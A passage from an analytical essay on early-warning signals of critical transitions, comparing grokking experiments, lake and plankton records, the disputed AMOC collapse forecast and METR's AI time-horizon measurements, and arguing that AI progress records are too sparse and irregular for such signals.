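E is the height of the hill and T is the strength of the jostling, which is proportional to the learning rate divided by the number of examples in each batch. Halving the learning rate doubles E/T, which lengthens a wait of 100τ₀ to 10,000τ₀. When Ersoy and Wiesner varied the learning rate over a tenfold range, the logarithm of the waiting time fell almost exactly on the predicted straight line.

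The learning rate, the data and β stay constant during each wait. The valley does not flatten, so recovery from small disturbances does not slow down, and the escape is a chance transition like the population collapses in Boettiger and Hastings's simulation. The bifurcation in this model happens at a critical β, where the valley with the learned feature disappears. If someone keeps raising β, recovery could therefore slow down before the network loses an ability, but there is no reason to expect this before a network gains one at constant β.

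The wait would also be memoryless. If the average wait is 5,500 epochs, the chance of escape in the next 100 is about 1.8%, whether the network has been trapped for 10 epochs or 10,000. An analyst who knew the height of the hill could estimate how often such networks escape, but could not predict when a particular one would.

The grokking runs of Truong and colleagues look too regular for a memoryless wait. Such a wait has a standard deviation equal to its average, but the confidence interval they report for their ten addition runs implies a standard deviation of roughly 4,000 steps, less than a third of the average. The steady fall in entropy is also hard to reconcile with a network sitting in an unchanging valley. Escape over many small hills in succession could explain both the regular timing and the falling entropy, and Ersoy and Wiesner predict one stage for each feature. But their direct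 evidence comes from tiny networks that they put into the trap themselves, and they accept that "grokking" may cover several mechanisms.

For warning purposes, the disagreement is about whether anything measurable changes during the plateau. In ordinary grokking, a feature of the network's internal organisation apparently does change, but researchers found that feature by studying this type of task. There is much less support here for the generic statistics that are supposed to work without such knowledge.

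### From checkpoints to model generations

Truong and colleagues fitted their formula to 1,428 measurements taken during training, but those came from ten runs and contained only ten dates of generalisation. Measuring twice as often would have doubled the number of measurements without adding any dates of generalisation.

Successive generations of AI models are even less like this kind of record. Neighbouring checkpoints come from one network learning the same task from the same data under the same settings, whereas a new model generation usually differs from the last in size, data and training method at once. There is also only one history of AI development, so there is no control in which developers held everything constant. The closest equivalent in biology would be Carpenter's lake experiment without the neighbouring control lake, with samples taken only a few times a year while the researchers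 kept changing the fish.

The tasks also differ greatly. Modular addition has one rule to discover and a complete list of right answers, so there is no dispute about when the change happens. A frontier model, meaning one more capable than all those released before it, learns many things at once. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, studied a task closer to a frontier model's, using a network of 3.6 million weights trained on Shakespeare. Counts of correct and incorrect words showed an abrupt shift from fragments to coherent words, which the usual training curves did not show. Hong and Hong identified the shift afterwards rather than forecasting it. Whether abilities appear abruptly as models get larger is a separate question, because it involves comparing finished networks.

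A developer could borrow the method of these experiments. A large training run produces many checkpoints, and small versions of the model take little enough compute to train many times. The developer could choose an indicator and an alarm level on some of the small runs, test them on others, including runs under conditions where the ability does not appear, and then apply them to the large run. However, the alarm level might not work at the larger scale. The entropy at which networks generalised differed between clock arithmetic and rearranging five objects, and in the weight-norm experiments the critical norm went from 42 to 67 when the number of possible values in the sums rose from 29 to 97.

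## Field records and forecasts made before the outcome was known

Researchers in the field cannot hold a lake's conditions steady or start again with fresh replicates, but they can guard against hindsight selection in two ways. They can include records in which no transition happened, to see how often the signals appear anyway, as ecologists have done with decades of monitoring data from lakes and seas. They can also publish a forecast before the outcome is known. The best-known example is a predicted date for the collapse of the Atlantic circulation.

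### Five lakes with known shifts

*Evaluating early-warning indicators of critical transitions in natural aquatic ecosystems* (Gsell, Scharfenberger and colleagues, 2016) tested the signals on some of the best lake records available. The team, which included Dakos, chose five lakes in Germany, the Netherlands, Estonia and the United States that had each changed abruptly and lastingly, and ecologists had a good idea of the mechanism in each case. The team obtained 16 series of fortnightly or monthly values from 14 measurements, such as water clarity and the amount of algae. Each series ended at a shift, which the team dated using three statistical tests for a step change, requiring at least two to agree to within a year.

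Four indicators were calculated for 16 series: lag-1 autocorrelation, standard deviation, skewness and the density ratio, which compares the strength of slow fluctuations with that of fast ones. At least one indicator moved in the expected direction in 14 series. Autocorrelation and the density ratio did so in ten series each, standard deviation in nine and skewness in seven.

These results are close to what coin tosses would give. In a stable system, an indicator drifts in the expected direction about half the time, which would mean 32 successes in 64 attempts. The lake data had 36. The density ratio rose in exactly the same ten series as autocorrelation, so there were only three separate indicators. If each of the three had a 50% chance of being right, at least one would be right in 14 of the 16 series. Autocorrelation and standard deviation rose together in five series, compared with four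 expected by chance.

Gsell and colleagues also compared each trend with the trends in 200 surrogate series, and repeated this test for every window length. A stable system would pass each test about one time in ten. Only three of the 64 trends passed at more than half of the window lengths, and 32 never passed.

To simulate a live forecast, the team removed the last year of each record, then the last two, and so on. Some trends were visible more than ten years before the shift. But 17 trends kept the expected sign even when only three years of data remained, and a manager can't judge when to act from a warning sign that has been present since almost the start of the record.

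All five lakes had changed, and Gsell and colleagues say they had no comparable records to use as controls, so the study could not measure false alarms in real stable lakes. Hindsight selection should have made the signals look better here, which makes their weak performance stronger evidence against them.

### 126 populations, most of them without a turning point

*Do early warning indicators consistently predict nonlinear change in long-term ecological data?* (Burthe, Henrys and colleagues, 2016) includes records without a transition. Its 126 series cover 55 kinds of organism, from algae to seabirds, in British lakes and the North Sea. The series are 25 to 264 years long, with an average of 39.

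The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each population's yearly numbers and classified its slope at every point as rising, falling or flat. A change from one class to another counted as a turning point. They found 81 turning points in 35 series and none in the other 91. They applied the same method to variance and autocorrelation, calculated in moving windows a quarter as long as the record. A signal counted as a hit if a turning point followed within ten years.

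Variance detected 16 of 80 turning points (20%) and gave 90 false alarms, so only 15% of its signals were right. Autocorrelation detected 19 of the 80 (24%) and gave 72 false alarms, so only 21% of its signals were right.

Burthe and colleagues report that false positives made up 53% of cases for variance and 47% for autocorrelation. These cases comprise hits, misses and unfounded signals, so the percentages are not false alarm rates in the sense used here. But their totals can be used to calculate how many series with and without turning points contained a signal at any time. Variance gave a signal in 21 of the 35 series with turning points (60%) and in 53 of the 91 without (58%). Autocorrelation gave one in 13 of the 35 (37%) and in 43 of the 91 (47%). This comparison ignores timing, but it suggests that the presence of a signal is almost no help in telling whether a series contains a turning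 point.

The team also tested whether signals came at a consistent interval before turning points. Only 34 combinations of series and indicator had both a signal and a turning point. Two of these gave significant results, about as many as chance alone would produce at a 5% cut-off.

Defenders of early-warning signals can fairly object that a turning point is not a critical transition. A seabird colony that grows for 20 years and then levels off has a turning point, but it may never have lost stability. Burthe and colleagues also counted both the start and the end of a rise in variance as signals, and they interpolated 85 of the plankton series to even intervals, which can create autocorrelation. They reply that theory also predicts slowing before gentler transitions. That is true of transcritical bifurcations, but a population can level off without any bifurcation.

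### Nine lakes sorted by type of change

A later test on nine lakes answers much of this objection, because the researchers first tried to establish which changes were critical transitions. The lakes included Windermere in England, Kinneret in Israel and Kasumigaura in Japan. The researchers counted a shift as a critical transition only if it met three conditions. The yearly totals of plant and animal plankton had to show a sudden break over time, show a matching break when plotted against a combined measure of water temperature, nitrate and phosphorus, and cluster around two separate levels.

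Each of the nine lakes had two plankton communities, one of plants and one of animals, and four of the 18 met the conditions for a critical transition. Several others had changed abruptly without meeting the conditions, including some that ecologists had accepted as regime shifts. Within a single lake, the plants could go through a critical transition while the animals did not. These classifications are still best guesses. Gsell and colleagues had included a decline in small crustaceans in Lake Washington among their likely critical transitions, but the nine-lake test classified that lake's animal plankton as having shifted abruptly without a bifurcation.

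The researchers then cut each record at its transition and separated it by genus. This gave 44 series that were approaching a critical transition and 242 that were not. The lakes' records were 9 to 30 years long, with a median of 17. The researchers tested single-series indicators, indicators that combine many genera, and EWSNet, a neural network trained on simulated transitions. For each approach, they picked the method of removing trends and seasons that gave the most correct predictions in the lakes with transitions. This favours the signals, since nobody could make that choice in advance.

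The next table compares these results with the rates calculated from Burthe and colleagues' totals. The combined indicator shown is the one that did best across all conditions.

| Test and indicator | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Burthe and colleagues, variance | 60% | 58% |
| Burthe and colleagues, autocorrelation | 37% | 47% |
| Nine lakes, EWSNet on unscaled data, monthly | 92% | 80% |
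| Nine lakes, EWSNet on scaled data, monthly | 12% | 23% |
| Nine lakes, best combined indicator, monthly | 62% | 51% |
| Nine lakes, best combined indicator, yearly | 70% | 48% |

The two EWSNet rows differ only in whether the researchers had rescaled the data. The unscaled version gave an alarm for nearly every series and the scaled version for very few, and neither could distinguish the series that were approaching a critical transition from those that were not. About 15% of the series were approaching one, and an alarm from the unscaled version raised the probability to only 17%.

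The best combined indicator did somewhat better, but it was the best of many, and its rates are very uncertain because only four communities were in transition. Averaged over all indicators, the most successful approach combined genera and added each new observation to a growing record. It classified 71% of yearly records correctly, with a 95% range of 47% to 87%, so even this result is compatible with guessing.

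In the laboratory, the best indicators for *Didinium* had detection rates about 60 to 70 percentage points above their false alarm rates. The largest such gap in the table is 22 points. Some of the difference must come from the lake records being noisier and shorter, and some from the many kinds of change they include. Both lake studies recommend something like limiting claims about the indicators to critical transitions with a known mechanism, but a lake manager who doesn't know what kind of change is coming can't apply that restriction in advance.

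### A date for the Atlantic collapse

The Atlantic circulation is harder to forecast than a lake, and the problem is in some ways closer to forecasting an AI threshold. There is only one Atlantic circulation, researchers have never observed it collapse, and they must infer most of its history from an indirect measure whose quality has changed over time.

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen used sea-surface temperatures since 1870. The circulation carries heat to an area south of Greenland, so a weaker circulation should leave that area cooler than it would otherwise be. Their index is the area's temperature minus twice the global ocean average, because they estimate that global warming alone would heat the area about twice as fast as the oceans as a whole. The index's variance and autocorrelation rose above their earlier range in 50-year windows centred on about 1970 and stayed above it in later windows.

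To turn this into a date, they added noise to the equation for a saddle-node bifurcation:

dX = −(A(X − m)² + λ)dt + σ dB

X is the index, m is its value at the threshold, A sets how strongly the system responds when X moves away from m, and σ dB is again the noise. The condition λ corresponds to −r in the lake's equation. It stays at a constant negative value until some unknown year, then rises linearly towards the threshold at zero. The Ditlevsens searched for the values, including the year in which λ reaches zero, that made the whole temperature record most probable.

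A date calculated this way depends on several assumptions. The index has to follow the circulation closely, and this equation has to describe the circulation even far from the threshold. The shocks have to be unrelated to each other and constant in strength. The pressure on the circulation must also have grown linearly and continue to do so, an assumption the Ditlevsens link to "business as usual" emissions.

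The published version gave 2057 as the most likely year, with a 95% confidence interval from 2025 to 2095. The University of Copenhagen (2023) announced that the circulation would collapse in that period "with 95 percent certainty". Many headlines featured 2025, although a collapse that early was very unlikely under the forecast.

In September 2024, the Ditlevsens archived corrected code under the title *CorrectionNatureCommunications2023*, explaining that they had found two coding errors. The journal published an *Author Correction* in August 2025. *Extrapolation from historical data cannot reliably predict the time of a potential AMOC collapse* (Morr, Ben-Yami and colleagues, 2026) gives the corrected interval as 2037 to 2109 and the most likely year as about 2065. Unless the collapse happens before 2037, nobody will be able to count the forecast as a failure until after 2109. Until then,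 critics can only test the method on simulated systems with known outcomes and check how much the date depends on the assumptions.

### How the method does when the answer is known

Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, simulated 10,000 records from a system with no threshold, adding a nonlinear downward trend and making the shocks gradually more correlated. The system could never tip, but the Ditlevsens' method gave a tipping date for every record. A simpler method, which extends the trend in autocorrelation, gave a date for about three-quarters of them.

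The first result is partly built into the method, because the Ditlevsens' equation always has a threshold and the fit only estimates when the system will reach it. As a safeguard, the Ditlevsens looked for significant rises in variance and autocorrelation before estimating a date. Morr and colleagues tested that safeguard as well. They replaced the squared term in the equation with a cubic one, which allows either an abrupt collapse or a smooth, reversible decline. This equation fitted the temperature record at least as well as the original, even after a penalty for its extra flexibility, and its best fit was a smooth decline with no collapse.

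Morr and colleagues then simulated 1,000 records from the smooth decline. About 75% passed the Ditlevsens' test for significant rises in variance and autocorrelation, which would be the safeguard's false alarm rate if the smooth model were true. For these simulated records, the dating method typically put a collapse in the middle of this century. The smooth model's better fit does not prove it true, and Morr and colleagues do not argue that a collapse is impossible. Their result shows that the record is not enough to tell whether the circulation is heading for collapse or gradually weakening.

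Ben-Yami and colleagues also cite a test of the method on a detailed climate model whose circulation collapses. Most 150-year stretches of the simulation, about the length of the real temperature record, did not give an accurate date for the collapse.

### How wide the interval should be

If analysts used the same method to calculate 95% confidence intervals for many systems, 95% of those intervals would contain the true date. This does not mean that a particular interval has a 95% chance of containing it, which is the interpretation given in the press release. To calculate that probability, analysts also have to specify how likely the various dates were before they saw the data.

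Morr and colleagues tested whether the method works even when the Ditlevsens' equation is correct. They simulated records from that equation with known collapse dates and calculated an interval for each. When the true date was 3924 and A was small, the original code's intervals almost never contained it. A version that allowed smaller values of A produced intervals that contained it 45% of the time. When the true date was 2174, the method had about a 15% chance of producing an interval at least as early as 2037 to 2109. It was much more reliable when the true values were close to the Ditlevsens' estimates, but an analyst cannot know whether they are.

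Much of the problem comes from a penalty in the fit that discourages small values of A, which tend to be associated with late dates. The table shows how much the interval depends on the penalty.

| Calculation | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| As first published | 2025–2095 |
| After the correction | 2037–2109 |
| No penalty, original code | 2042–2834 |
| No penalty, improved code | 2042–5108 |
| Bayesian, with a weaker assumption about A | 2055–2512 |

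The correction barely changes the earliest date but moves the latest by centuries or millennia. The earliest date may matter more to somebody deciding how urgently to cut emissions. But all five intervals depend on the assumptions that the equation is right and that a collapse is coming.

### The temperature record

Ships took few temperature measurements in the nineteenth century, and most came from a small number of routes. The dataset the Ditlevsens used fills the gaps with estimates that stay close to the average where measurements are sparse, which reduces the variance in the early decades. Part of the later rise in variance therefore comes from the increase in measurements. Other datasets fill the gaps differently, and the variance of the same index does not rise throughout the record in any of them.

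Ben-Yami and colleagues used the original code and got dates from the 2000s to the 3000s for the Ditlevsens' index, depending on the dataset. With another widely used index of the circulation, the date was sometimes infinite. Morr and colleagues repeated the comparison with the corrected code, and the dates still spanned thousands of years.

Morr and colleagues also question the index. At the same latitudes in the Pacific, the sea warmed about as fast as the global average, which is a reason to subtract the global average once instead of twice. That change moves the estimated date to around 2100. They also found that the Ditlevsens had left out a step in weighting the temperatures by area and had included places covered by sea ice, where the water stays at freezing point. When they corrected these two problems, variance and autocorrelation no longer passed the Ditlevsens' initial test. This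 is more damaging than the argument about dates, because it removes the evidence of an approaching threshold in that index, though other indices might still show one.

### From the date to the signal itself

The critics do not oppose early-warning signals. Niklas Boers, a co-author of both critiques, published evidence of slowing in the Atlantic in 2021. Ben-Yami and colleagues argue that detecting a loss of stability is a more modest task than predicting when a collapse will happen. In their earlier work, the recovery rate in several indices of the circulation still fell significantly after they allowed for errors in the data. When they included the same errors in an estimate of the collapse date, the range ran from 2050 to infinity.

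Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points*, are also cautious about early warning signals. In a simple model of the Atlantic, they increased the flow of fresh water under a strong feedback, which leads to an abrupt collapse, and under a weak one, which leads to a smooth decline. The warning signals, variance and autocorrelation, rose significantly in both cases.

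They suggest a calculation that sets the two explanations against each other:

odds of a tipping point after the signal = likelihood ratio × odds before the signal

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed signal if a tipping point is approaching, divided by its probability if one is not. Suppose an analyst measures a Kendall's tau of 0.3, which is significantly higher than a stationary system would usually give. In this example, tau tends to be even higher when the model is approaching a tipping point, so 0.3 is about five times as likely under a smooth decline without one, and the likelihood ratio is 0.191. If experts had put the odds of a tipping point at one to two beforehand, a probability of 33%, the significant signal would lower the odds to about 0.096, a probability of 9%.

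The numbers are only an illustration, and a different tau could have raised the probability. But the example shows why an analyst has to both rule out chance and know what the signal would look like if the main alternative were true.

In 2026, researchers still disagreed about whether the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) was nearing a tipping point. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) concludes that it is. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions*, describe earlier evidence of slowing as a robust warning but accept that the timing is uncertain. *Recent and early 20th century destabilization of the subpolar North Atlantic* reports signs of instability in shells from both periods. The circulation did not collapse after the earlier episode, so a loss of stability in this region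 is not always followed by collapse. *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre* (2026) disputes that the circulation has weakened at all.

Some of the concern about a collapse of the Atlantic circulation doesn't depend on these statistics. According to RealClimate (2025), a blog by climate scientists, the circulation passes a tipping point and later shuts down in many standard simulations of future warming. *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course* proposes a warning sign specific to the Atlantic, the amount of fresh water the circulation carries across the ocean's southern edge. This amount reached a minimum before the collapse in the paper's simulation.

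van Westen and Dijkstra (2026), in *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse*, simulated the ocean in fine detail and found another candidate. As the circulation weakened, the Gulf Stream drifted north near Cape Hatteras, on the US east coast. It then jumped 219 km in two years, a few decades before the collapse. Satellites show a significant northward drift there between 1993 and 2024. That matches the gradual stage of the simulation, but the jump came from a single simulated collapse, so nobody knows how often it would happen without one. Rietkerk and colleagues raise the same question about the fresh-water sign.

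### The case for measuring resilience

The signals perform clearly worse when records without a transition are included. In the plankton and ecological records, the signals appeared almost as often without a transition as with one. It is harder to say how much performance falls when the outcome is unknown, because the Atlantic forecast has no result yet. The simulations suggest that the forecast's stated confidence was far too high, but they cannot show whether its date is wrong.

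Supporters have responded by making weaker claims. After the five-lake study, Marten Scheffer told Resource (2017), a Wageningen University magazine, that "a shift can never be predicted". The cyanobacteria team had reached a similar conclusion in 2012. Scheffer said researchers could still measure whether a system was losing vitality, and that his group now spoke of "indicators of resilience" instead of early-warning signals. The signals had been attractive as a way to predict collapse, but a manager who learns that a lake has become less resilient still does not know whether or when it will collapse.

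Long satellite records are probably the best field data for this narrower purpose. A satellite measures thousands of places at regular intervals with the same instrument, so researchers can compare regions under different pressures instead of relying on the history of one place. Researchers have reported a widespread loss of resilience in the Amazon since the early 2000s. Rietkerk and colleagues note that this loss seems to be associated with drought and human disturbance. One would expect that pattern if the signal were real, and a change of instrument could not easily produce it.

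Neighbouring places share the same weather, so testing thousands of places does not give thousands of independent tests. Rietkerk and colleagues examined 150 years of a simulated climate, including the great eruption of 1257. Autocorrelation rose significantly across 20% of the Earth's surface and variance across 24%, although a test at the 5% level should give about 5% if each place were stable. Neither result was significant after allowing for the correlation between places. To count as evidence of slowing, signals would have to cover more than 13% of the surface in periods with little volcanic activity and more than 30% in the period with the eruption.

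Because satellites wear out, a long vegetation record combines data from several instruments. If a newer instrument has less noise, autocorrelation can rise where the data are joined even if the forest has not changed. Ben-Yami and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis with different measures of the same system and carrying the known errors through to the result. For the Amazon, that means checking whether the loss of resilience appears in more than one vegetation index, because researchers do not yet agree which index best reflects the forest's stability.

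## How short and uneven the record of AI model generations is

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI systems can do on their own, keeps the best-known record of AI progress. This record is much less regular than a satellite's, because it gains a point only when a company releases a better model, and the measuring instrument has changed several times. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's measure, the time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that a model completes with 50% probability.

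The main alternative is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score for each model estimated from many benchmarks. It covers more kinds of ability, but Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that it is harder to interpret because its units don't correspond to anything outside the index.

### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest take a person a few seconds and the hardest about 30 hours. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. If nobody completed a task, a researcher estimates the time instead. Each AI model attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt pass or fail.

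The next step is to fit a curve to each model's results. A research note from METR gives the formula, which can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 0.6, the model passes about 70% of half-hour tasks and 30% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds four times out of five, is about 12 minutes.

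METR calculates each model's horizon without using its release date. It then plots the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long tasks take people. AI agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

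Repeating a task adds little information. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that a model's attempts at a task would all have the same result about 60% of the time if the attempts were independent. In METR's data, they all had the same result 83% of the time.

### Tens of thousands of attempts, eleven models

The first version of the measure used 170 tasks. By January 2026 it covered 33 models, 17 of which had been frontier models. That month, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* raised the number of tasks to 228 but re-estimated only 14 models, 11 of which had been at the frontier. Companies had withdrawn some of the others, some would have taken a lot of work to test with the new software, and some had been too far behind the frontier to affect the trend.

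*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) counts 41,629 attempts in the data for the first version and 24,008 for the second. When used to study how the frontier moves over time, these attempts reduce to 17 and 11 data points. The grokking experiments likewise had many measurements but few transitions.

METR added eight more models between February and May 2026, but a model extends the frontier series only if it beats all its predecessors. METR also warns against treating its list as a complete record of the most capable models. An evaluation takes at least one or two weeks, and METR gives priority to models that matter for its work on risk. In mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 had no published horizon. A model can therefore be missing from the record because METR has not had time to evaluate it.

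Adding the 80% horizons would give analysts more data, but METR (2026) notes that these are not fully independent of the 50% horizons, since both come from the same two-parameter curve. It also notes that better performance on hard tasks can even lower a model's 80% horizon, because it makes the fitted curve less steep. Adding weaker models would give more points, but would not lengthen the period the data cover.

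### The same models on different tasks

Version 1.1 shows how much the record depends on the choice of tasks. METR removed 15 tasks, added 73 and updated 53, and the horizons of the same models changed. The last column of the table converts each change in horizon into days of progress, using the new doubling time of 131 days.

| Model | First version, minutes | Version 1.1, minutes (95% interval) | Change | Equivalent progress |
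|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% | −82 days |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% | −162 days |
| o3 | 94 | 121 (74–201) | +29% | +48 days |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 (117–480) | +55% | +83 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 (170–729) | +11% | +19 days |

The largest revision equals more than five months of progress, which is longer than the average gap between frontier models. It also leaves the March and November 2023 GPT-4 models almost level in version 1.1, whereas the November model was clearly ahead in the first version.

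The trend became steeper because the horizons of older models fell and those of newer models rose. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89. METR describes the first change as 20% faster progress, but in doublings per year the increase is 26%, from 2.2 to 2.8. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and therefore reflect a slightly different trend.

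The estimate of 131 days is just inside the first version's 95% interval of 129 to 211 days. This is only limited reassurance, because the interval describes how much the estimate might vary with an entirely new set of tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* points out that the two versions share 155 tasks and 1,707 attempts, so they are not independent replications. Replacing or changing only part of the set moved the estimate almost to the lower end of the interval.

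The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days. But METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so the three oldest points are identical in both trends, which helps keep the estimated doubling time from changing.

The data on how long tasks take humans is weakest for the longest tasks. METR increased the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but the number with measured human times fell from six to five. For the other 26, it used estimates.

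### A correction and a ceiling

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, where a penalty on large values of β had made every curve too shallow. This had inflated the 50% horizon for the strongest models, and the correction lowered some recent estimates by up to 20%. Estimates for older models changed less, so the correction altered the shape of the trend as well as its level.

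The most affected models are those close to the limit of the task set, where there are few tasks left to fail. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours after the correction. METR's research note reports that this fell to nine hours when the model was treated as having passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, even though that change could only improve its record. In the real data, a few failures on easy tasks had flattened the whole curve, pushing the 50% point out towards longer tasks.

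Fitting other reasonable curves lowers recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowers the estimate for Opus 4.6 to about seven hours, mostly because the model did very well on a handful of public research-engineering tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR considers the high scores legitimate, but the drop still shows how much a few tasks matter. In an interview quoted in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), METR's Joel Becker said that when the estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 14.5 hours, adding or removing a single task could have changed it to something like eight or 20.

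*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. At a doubling time of 131 days, progress from the low end to the high end would take almost 16 months. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, so this one measurement cannot show whether progress had sped up.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its plot, with a notice reading "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." METR had added no later model when Nguyen and Fithian analysed the plot in October.

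Testing models on longer tasks is expensive. Lee notes that METR pays people at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to make it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, was published on 20 November. It added more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but others lagged. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful.

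METR had little choice but to update its tasks once models were passing most of the hardest ones, and the update makes the measure more relevant. But changing the tasks at the end of the record complicates early warning, because a bend in the trend at that point could come from the models or from the new tasks. Analysts can tell which only by testing enough of the older models on the new tasks.

### Which results survive reanalysis

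*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, examines the uncertainty in METR's figures for how long tasks take humans. METR treats each figure as exact, although it may rest on one or two successful attempts or on an estimate. METR suggests in a research note that about 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four.

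ErnestScribbler calculated how this uncertainty affects the results. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but horizons changed much more. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. Counting the failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise them by 28–47%.

If every human time is too short by the same factor, every horizon is too short by that factor, which shifts the whole line on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope. The slope changes only if the error differs between short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could cause such a difference, but could not test this without more data from METR.

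The 10% figure also depends on the tasks staying the same. When METR changed the tasks, the doubling time since 2023 fell by 21%. Both results fit METR's view that the choice of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty.

Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential trend either. There is strong evidence that horizons have grown roughly exponentially for years, and the doubling time is known to within perhaps a few tens of per cent. But an early-warning signal depends on how individual points scatter around the trend, and those points are the least reliable part of this record.

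### No resting state to recover to

Slowing recovery can be a warning only if there is a stable state to recover to, and a time horizon has no such state. It has grown from about two seconds for GPT-2 to many hours, and nothing returns it to an earlier level. This is the main problem, and even perfect measurement would not solve it.

An analyst could subtract the straight line from the logarithms of the horizons and treat the remaining deviations as equivalent to a lake's fluctuations around its stable state. This works only if some process returns the frontier to the line after a deviation, and it is hard to say what that process would be. When one company releases an unusually strong model, its rivals try to catch up, which could push later models further above the line.

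The definition of a frontier model can also make a series look as if it has recovered from a deviation. Each frontier model must beat the last, so the series can never fall. After an exceptionally good model, no new point appears until another model beats it, and by then the trend line may have caught up. The deviation seems to have faded, but only because the record leaves out every model that failed to set a new high.

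Measurement error can also produce false versions of the two warning signs, rising autocorrelation and rising variance. The same few tasks largely determine the horizons of models of similar strength. If the human times for those tasks are too long, all of these models land above the trend line, which raises autocorrelation. Variance can rise because measurements become noisier near the ceiling. The 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran from 32 to 106 minutes. Comparing it with the interval for Opus 4.6 on a logarithmic scale suggests that the variance of the measurement error had grown more than fourfold. Because all models attempt the same tasks, they share some of that error. The scatter between models would therefore grow by less, but it could still grow enough to cause a false alarm.

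Then there is the time between releases, because lag-1 autocorrelation fades as the gap between observations grows. Suppose that AI progress did have a stable trend and returned to it with a recovery time of two weeks. The 11 frontier models in version 1.1 run from March 2023 to November 2025, an average gap of about three months. By the formula used earlier for the lake, an analyst would see these autocorrelations as recovery slowed:

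| Recovery time | Lag-1 autocorrelation at a three-month gap |
|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 0.002 |
| 4 weeks | 0.04 |
| 8 weeks | 0.20 |
| 26 weeks | 0.61 |

Even if recovery became four times slower, autocorrelation would rise only to 0.20. With 11 points, a single estimate near zero has a standard error of about 0.30, so the change would be too small to detect. If recovery took six months to begin with, autocorrelation would be high enough to measure in principle, but the whole record would span only about five recovery times.

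A moving window reduces the data further. Eleven points with a five-point window give only seven values, and at most two of the windows share no points. For seven independent values, a Kendall's tau of about 0.62 or more is significant at the 5% level under the standard test. If tau were spread evenly between −1 and 1, as it seemed to be in Boettiger and Hastings's stable simulations, roughly one stable record in five would reach that threshold. In the earlier example, detecting a sudden rise in autocorrelation from 0.5 to 0.8 took 152 points. At one frontier model every three months, that would be 38 years of releases, and they would have to be evenly spaced.

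No one appears to have published an attempt to calculate variance or autocorrelation trends across generations of AI models and use them as a warning. METR, Nguyen and Fithian, and ErnestScribbler study the level of the horizons and the slope of the trend. Other analysts have tested whether the slope has changed, a test that does not require a resting state.

### How scoring can create a threshold

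An ability can also appear abruptly because of how a test is scored. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a correct answer is 50 tokens long, the test accepts only a perfect answer, and the model has the same independent probability of getting each token right. The chance of a perfect answer is that probability raised to the 50th power.

| Accuracy per token | Average errors in 50 tokens | Perfect 50-token answers | Answer length with a 50% chance of being perfect |
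|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 5 | 0.5% | 7 tokens |
| 0.95 | 2.5 | 8% | 14 tokens |
| 0.98 | 1 | 36% | 34 tokens |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 61% | 69 tokens |
| 0.999 | 0.05 | 95% | 693 tokens |

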